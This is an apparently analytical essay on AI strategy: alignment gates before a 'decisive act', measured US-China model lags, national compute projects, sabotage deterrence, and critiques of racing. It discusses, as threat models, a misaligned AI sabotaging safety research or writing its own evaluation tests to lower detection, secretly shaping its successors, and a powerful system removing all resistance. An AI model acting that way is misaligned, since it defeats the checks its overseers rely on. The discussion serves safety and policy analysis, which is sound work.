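The danger is greatest when the system helps to build the tools used to evaluate it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is misaligned, and that independent tests would catch 90% of misaligned systems. The chance that the system is misaligned and passes is then 1%. If the system also helped to write the tests, and this lowered the detection rate to 50%, that chance would rise to 5%. These invented numbers illustrate the same common-cause failure that can affect parallel routes, here with one hidden fault defeating both the product and the check on it.

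The roadmap ranks sabotage of safety research as the second greatest concern before handoff, after the possibility that AI systems will secretly shape the systems that replace them. In both cases, later decisions would rest on the corrupted work, so an error would become harder to undo with every month.

A project can keep most of the time savings by dividing the work. People, or older and weaker systems that researchers understand better, can start immediately on whatever they can design. The new system can produce designs that experts can check in full, provided nobody connects or uses the results until the system passes its tests. Anything experts cannot check should wait. In the six-month version, leaving two months of building until after the alignment gate would make the project take 10 months instead of 8, still seven fewer than doing everything in sequence.

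### Acting before alignment is verified

Dropping the gate means assuming that the unfinished alignment work would have changed nothing important. If that assumption is wrong, the project may have used its most powerful system to remove everyone who could have resisted it, and the project probably could not undo this.

No published plan recommends acting with an untested system to save time. But the roadmap comes closer than its order of steps suggests, because it would lengthen the pause if there were signs of deception by the systems and shorten it if rivals were close. A company with a rival a month behind might therefore hand off on evidence it would have rejected if the rival were a year behind. The roadmap also predicts that real companies will not make a deliberate decision, but will keep making their systems more capable until people can no longer follow what is happening and the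 handoff takes place by default.

As with any irreversible step, the choice depends on the danger of waiting. If a rival has a 5% chance each month of reaching a dangerous capability first, and that would be as bad as acting with a misaligned system, saving two months avoids about 10 percentage points of risk. The gate is worth keeping if the last two months of alignment work would reduce the risk of misalignment by more than that.

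The exact threshold depends on how likely the system is to be aligned already. The chance that no rival arrives is 90% during a two-month wait, but only 36% during a 20-month wait. The next table shows how far the extra work would have to raise the chance of alignment for waiting to be the better choice.

| Chance the system is aligned at month 4 | Chance needed to justify waiting 2 more months | Chance needed to justify waiting 20 more months |
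|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 28% |
| 30% | 33% | 84% |
| 50% | 55% | Not possible |
| 90% | 99.7% | Not possible |

A short wait is easy to justify unless the project already has very good reason to trust its system. The 20-month column is much harder to accept, because it implies that a project should act on roughly even odds that its system is trustworthy rather than spend 20 months making sure.

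A project in this position should try to reduce the monthly danger. If an agreement or a partial slowdown cut it from 5% to 1%, a 20-month wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 61% or more. This is the strongest reason to prepare inspection early, because inspection can allow more time for alignment before any intervention, as well as keep rivals from restarting after one.

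The assumption that a rival's arrival is as bad as misalignment is also doubtful. Lifland gives even the race in Plan D a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover. If a rival's arrival is only three-quarters as bad as acting with a misaligned system, the two months avoid about 7 points of risk instead of 10.

The people making the calculation would probably also get the 5% monthly danger wrong. They would be guessing about a secretive competitor, and a high guess would support the action they had spent months preparing. In 1942 Bush thought Germany might be up to a year ahead when it was actually behind. If the true monthly danger were 1%, saving two months would avoid only 2 percentage points of risk.

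The gate can fail. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares as expecting that people working with AI systems on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the right answer may be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and doubts that people would listen. A gate is of little use if "stop" is not an acceptable result. The project therefore needs to prepare an alternative in advance, such as a longer pause or an offer to negotiate. Otherwise, its leaders may respond to a failed test by looking for a more favourable one.

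Choosing an intervention that people can call off would also make errors less harmful. Reversibility is one of the four principles of Plan A in *AI 2040*. The scenario favours advancing AI through bigger data centres over better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. A decisive act that suspended training for a fixed period would leave some room to correct a mistake, but only if the AI system that carried it out still allowed people to end the suspension.

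### How much time a successful act would buy

All these schedules stop once enforcement is in place, but the project may not then have as long as it needs, even if the act works perfectly. Alexander gives several reasons why an agreement between governments might not last. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons followed decades of similar agreements, but Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of existing chips, which *AI 2040* calculates could support a dangerous secret project after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms would also make such a project steadily easier to hide.

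Compelling rivals to comply would face the same technical problems. It might avoid a vote to leave the treaty, but the rivals would never have agreed to anything.

Even perfect enforcement might not give the project much time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* is an online essay about what its author calls internal time pressure. It describes a scenario in which an AI system has permanently removed every threat from competing projects. The people in charge are humans with enhanced abilities. The system runs them as software and gives them unlimited time to think. They plan to spend that time studying what goals to give a much more powerful AI that would act on its own.

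Then the newest and most capable members of the group notice that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the other members find out, they can vote to exclude the newest ones from the decision. The newest members therefore have a reason to persuade everyone to launch the powerful AI quickly, with a well-known set of goals that nobody has examined carefully. They might honestly think that an undiscovered flaw in those goals is a smaller risk than losing their influence.

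The scenario is elaborate, and each detail makes it less likely. In the essay's other example, which needs no enhanced humans, a country requires a two-thirds majority to launch such an AI. The current majority is large enough but shrinks every year, so it may decide to launch while it still can. Something similar could happen in any government that expects to lose an election or any company whose founders expect to lose control.

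The essay supports its warning about hidden flaws with a real case. One well-known proposal would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. A version that settles disagreements through a kind of parliament would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and nobody noticed this for years. So a group that rushed to launch a familiar proposal could be making a terrible mistake even if the AI worked exactly as intended.

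A commenter objected to the essay's original title, which said that a "pivotal act AI" might not buy much time. The commenter argued that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another reader pointed out that Arbital's definition has no such requirement, and the essay's author changed the title for a different reason. Under either definition, a project can test its tools and count its rivals' chips before it acts, but it can't easily predict how its own leaders will behave afterwards.

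The AI Futures Project describes a similar danger that doesn't involve enhanced humans. If a company succeeds in aligning its systems, a very small group, or even one person, might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The systems would offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Anyone who feared that a colleague might choose one of those would have a reason to act first.

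A project could reduce this pressure before the act by settling who controls the system afterwards, how long it must be limited to enforcement, and whose consent a further step would need. This work needs no advanced AI, so it could start immediately and would not lengthen the schedule. It may be harder than it sounds, because the rules would restrain the same people who have the power to make them. Without them, if a halt could last ten years but the people in charge expect to lose power in two, researchers may get only two years to work on alignment.

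## Measured leads and strategic analyses of how rivals would respond

Published plans assume leads ranging from one month to three years. Researchers can check part of that range by comparing companies' released models. However, they can't measure how rivals would react to seeing a decisive act coming, and that reaction could shorten the lead while the project was still preparing to use it.

### How far Chinese models trail

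Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. For each day since 2023, its researchers take the best Chinese model and find the last day on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months up to the end of 2025, with an average of seven. The 14-month gap began with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

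Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. This doesn't mean China nearly halved the gap, because the newer estimate uses an easier test, which counts an open model as having caught up if the older closed model is not clearly better, allowing for errors in the scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months. Epoch's previous estimate for open models, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so this gap may have grown slightly.

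The result also depends on which date the researchers count back to. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026. That was higher than the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, but lower than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Kimi was five months behind if the researchers count back to the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, and more than eight months behind if they count back to GPT-5's release.

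When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, it estimated in its technical report, quoted by Simon Willison, that V4 was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls this estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months and adds that the gap may be widening.

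CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put V4 about eight months behind. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly because they chose different tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looks about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI included tests that the developers had not seen. V4 scored 96–97% on three sets of competition mathematics, where GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so those tests could hardly show a gap. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. CAISI, an American agency, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, both have an interest in the answer, but CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because the agency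 committed to its tests before it saw the results.

Claims that the two countries are nearly level often rest on a different kind of measurement. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The top American model's lead over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The 1.7% lead was about 24 rating points, so voters would have preferred the American model about 53% of the time. People asking everyday questions may barely notice a difference that would matter greatly in a long research project. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a gap of around 3% and calls it the lowest on record, so it must use another measure.

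In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 noted that Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and only seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, but argued that the published benchmarks were misleading. A week after Kimi K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best American models on cybersecurity tasks, though above GLM-5.2, which had probably been the best open model in June.

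The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the newest figures, though only for cybersecurity. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model from October matched an American one from June, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The latest government comparison of overall ability is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

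| Source | Models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 3–6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 overall, 4 on cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | Open and closed on cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 |
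| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro on cybersecurity, October 2026 | about 4 |

A lag of four to eight months fits nearly all of this evidence, but it may grow. In November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, part of the lead is under American control.

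### Smaller leads among American companies

A company's closest rival is usually another American company. Between 5 February and 23 April 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all released models that score between 155 and 160 on Epoch's index. OpenAI gained about eight points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the spread amounts to four or five months of progress at most. The margins of error are wider than the spread. On the central estimates, OpenAI took the top score from Google in December 2025, Google regained it in February, and OpenAI took it back in March.

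A company that acted alone would therefore have to stop several American competitors as well as the Chinese ones, and it might have only weeks to do it. A merged national project would absorb the American competitors, so its deadline would depend on how far the Chinese ones lagged behind.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use released models, so they can understate a developer's lead. A forum post from spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example. Kimi K2.6 came out two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and narrowly beat it on one combined index, but Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February. Counting Mythos, the post put the gap at about six months.

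Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the lead may be too low because the leading companies do not always release their best models. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. A project's leaders would know their own position but would have to guess their rival's, as Vannevar Bush did in 1942.

Holding models back probably also lengthens the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation seems to help followers most, perhaps cutting the computing power they need several-fold. A leader that stopped selling access to its best model would take that help away.

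Followers also copy ideas. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But even a company that understood a new model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own. Three months is therefore a rough minimum for the lead, unless a rival steals the model, which ends the lead as soon as the rival can run it.

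### What a month of lead is worth

These estimates measure how long ago the leader was where its rival is now, but a schedule depends on how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current position. The two times are the same only if both sides move at the same steady speed.

Suppose the leader is seven points ahead and both sides gain one point a month. The rival is seven months behind on either definition. Then AI tools double the leader's speed but not the rival's. Seven months later, the leader is 14 points ahead. The rival has just reached the score the leader had seven months earlier, so the published estimate would still be seven months. But at its present speed, the rival needs 14 months to reach the leader's current score, or seven if it gets equally good tools.

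Epoch AI expects AI-accelerated research to favour companies with the most computing power, since they can run more copies of the best models. That would widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI-accelerated research already matters.

Faster research also fits more work into each month. If alignment research doubles in speed, a seven-month lead allows 14 months of work at the old speed. Negotiators and inspectors still have only about seven months, so enforcement becomes more likely to finish last.

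### What pooling national computing power could do

A government could also try to enlarge the lead. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what the United States could achieve by bringing private computing power into one project and spending on the scale of earlier national efforts. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak and the Apollo programme 0.8%; the latter share would now be about $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho calculated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That run would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

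The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. Merging existing computing power, without any extra money, would give the project four or five times as much as the largest company has and bring progress forward by about a year.

Some of the two years may no longer be available. According to Epoch AI, American companies were already building data centres on a larger scale by April 2026 than the Manhattan and Apollo projects at their peaks. The year from merging would remain, but reorganising several companies would take up some of it. Berg and Ho also warn that a very large training run needs a series of smaller trial runs first, and money can't eliminate the time these take.

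A bigger training run also brings a dangerous system closer. The extra computing power would make the act safer only if the project used it for alignment research, or used its larger lead to wait.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He argues that a two-year lead would let the project spend some of its time on alignment at the most dangerous point, while a two-month lead would leave no time for caution. He also wants much stricter security, because a rival that stole the key algorithms or the model itself could erase the lead overnight. Once an American victory was clear, he proposes, the United States would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their cooperation,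 as it did with civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

The measured lag is much closer to two months than to two years. Adding Berg and Ho's one or two years to a seven-month lag gives 19 to 31 months, so a merged project might reach Aschenbrenner's target. But that sum assumes that China would not pool its own computing power, step up its spying, or interfere with the American project, and that the American government would spend its lead on safety after working so hard to get it.

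### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think rivals such as China would sabotage a state's AI project before it reached superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that rivals would do so because a state close to superintelligence threatens them whether it succeeds or fails, since it might dominate them or lose control of the system. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke a response, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of their AI work.

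If these analyses are right, a project has until its rival catches up or decides to strike, whichever comes first, so a 14-month lead is worth little if the rival strikes in month 5.

Deterrence of this kind works only if the rival can see the project, tell when it has become dangerous, and do enough damage to delay it. The project Berg and Ho describe would be easy to see, because nobody can hide a site that uses more electricity than New York. Telling when it had become dangerous would be much harder. One of two identical data centres could be running a harmless model and the other a decisive one, and the change from harmless to decisive might take weeks.

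Attacks on the Norwegian heavy-water plant hurt the German programme because it had no other good source of heavy water. Similar attacks on one American plant would have done less harm, because the Manhattan Project had other routes at other sites. Parallel routes therefore protect a project against sabotage as well as technical failure. But a rival that sees its chance of an effective strike disappearing may attack before the project has finished spreading out.

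### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation. Each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, and an attack is unmistakable. By contrast, a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before losing its own ability to resist, because afterward it couldn't retaliate. Its leaders would have to guess what the rival's unfinished system was about to become, and they might wait too long or attack a project that posed no threat.

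Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had not yet started operating. Some historians argue that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI company whose data centre was sabotaged might likewise rebuild at smaller, hidden sites, which would make later inspection harder.

Nuclear weapons offer a fairly clear threshold, since a country has either tested a bomb or not. AI improves gradually, and the same chips run hospital software, search engines and research into dangerous systems. A government that announced a red line would struggle to define it, and a rival could always say it had not quite crossed the line. The comparison with the Manhattan Project can also make a race look more inevitable than it is, since Germany was never close to a bomb.

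### Arguments against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If the winner will gain a decisive military advantage, as the race's supporters believe, then the loser has a strong reason to start a war before it loses, and the winner has a system so powerful that failing to control it would be a disaster. Even a successful project could leave a small group with enough power to overturn democracy at home.

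Katzke and Futerman also think that governments have mistaken a trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both hold back, and races only out of fear that the other will.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, racing when its rival also races at 3, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that its rival will too. Better inspection could raise its confidence above that level. But if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 6, the government should race however much it trusts its rival.

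The value of racing alone depends heavily on whether the winner could control its system. As alignment research improves, the leader has more reason to think it could win safely, so the trust dilemma may turn into a prisoner's dilemma just as the project becomes able to act. Agreements would be easier to reach before that shift.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leaves alignment researchers too little time. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate everyone else. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

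Their doubt about domination applies especially to a decisive act. A country that reached AGI first would still face other countries with nuclear weapons, and governments that could ban its products or seize its companies' property. If its advantage was large but incomplete, attempting a decisive act might provoke all its rivals without stopping any of them. Defenders of such an act can reply that it only has to end dangerous AI projects, which is much less than world domination. But rivals would find that hard to believe, since a system that could end those projects might well be able to dominate the world too.

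None of this fully answers Yudkowsky's case, which assumes that other developers will build a dangerous system if nobody stops them. Even if a race is bad for everyone, a leader might not be able to end it by slowing down. The critics' alternative needs an agreement that also covers those developers, and the American and Chinese governments have not yet made one.

### Whether the intention itself does harm

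Critch's objection in *Pivotal Act Intentions* applies long before anyone has a system capable of a pivotal act. An institution that plans to shut down everyone else's AI projects by force has to hire people who are comfortable being hostile to the rest of the world. Other organisations will distrust it and refuse to work with it. As it grows, its members will begin to distrust one another and to suspect that newcomers will betray the plan. If it ever gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use that system before competitors can defend themselves.

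Critch also thinks the usual argument for a decisive act ignores outside help. A group with a safe and very capable AI system could demonstrate it, persuade governments that the danger was real, and support a legitimate effort to control the technology.

Defenders of the idea answer that governments might respond far too slowly. They often cite gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which governments did not ban after Covid-19. The US government did restrict funding for some of this research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. The example shows that governments can respond, but this response took longer than any lead anyone has measured. Defenders also say that a decisive act need not be violent or hostile, and that if the danger is real, someone has to think about how to stop it, even if that makes other people nervous.

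Critch's account of what happens inside an institution seems stronger than his account of how outsiders would react. The Manhattan Project shows how years of preparation can lead people to use what they have built, even after the original reason has gone. Outside governments, however, can see a company's computing power, staff and capabilities but not its intentions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument implies that these would alarm governments even if the company had no plan to stop anyone. Renouncing a decisive act would reassure rivals only if they could verify it.

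### Secrecy then and visible preparation now

Groves could overlap his steps on an enormous scale without provoking Germany because German intelligence never understood what the plants were for, though Soviet spies did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov also noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An AI company that suddenly stopped releasing models might give itself away the same way.

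A modern project would leave many other traces, including chip orders, power lines, job advertisements and construction sites visible by satellite. Overlapping the project's steps makes these traces appear earlier. In the invented schedule with six months of alignment, starting to build immediately shortened the project from 12 months to 8, but building also began six months sooner.

Suppose a project has a 14-month lead, and its rivals notice as soon as it starts building and then work 25% faster. If the project waits until month 6 to build, its lead shrinks to 12.4 months and it finishes in month 12, with less than two weeks to spare. If it builds at once, its lead shrinks to 11.2 months, but it finishes in month 8, with more than three months to spare. The rivals' reaction reduces the benefit of overlapping from 4 months to 2.8.

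The comparison changes if rivals respond with sabotage. Suppose that each month after they notice, they have a 5% chance of wrecking the project. The project that waits is exposed for six months, for a total risk of 26%, while the overlapped project is exposed for eight months, for a total risk of 34%. In this example, building early helps if the rival responds by speeding up but hurts if it responds with sabotage, and the leader may not know in advance which to expect.

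A project could reduce the problem by starting with the preparations that reveal least. Drafting rules and settling who is in charge leave few traces, and a new data centre looks much like the others companies are building. But the project gains by showing inspection technology to rivals. They need time to test it before they will rely on it, and letting them inspect the project's own data centres first gives them some reason not to strike.
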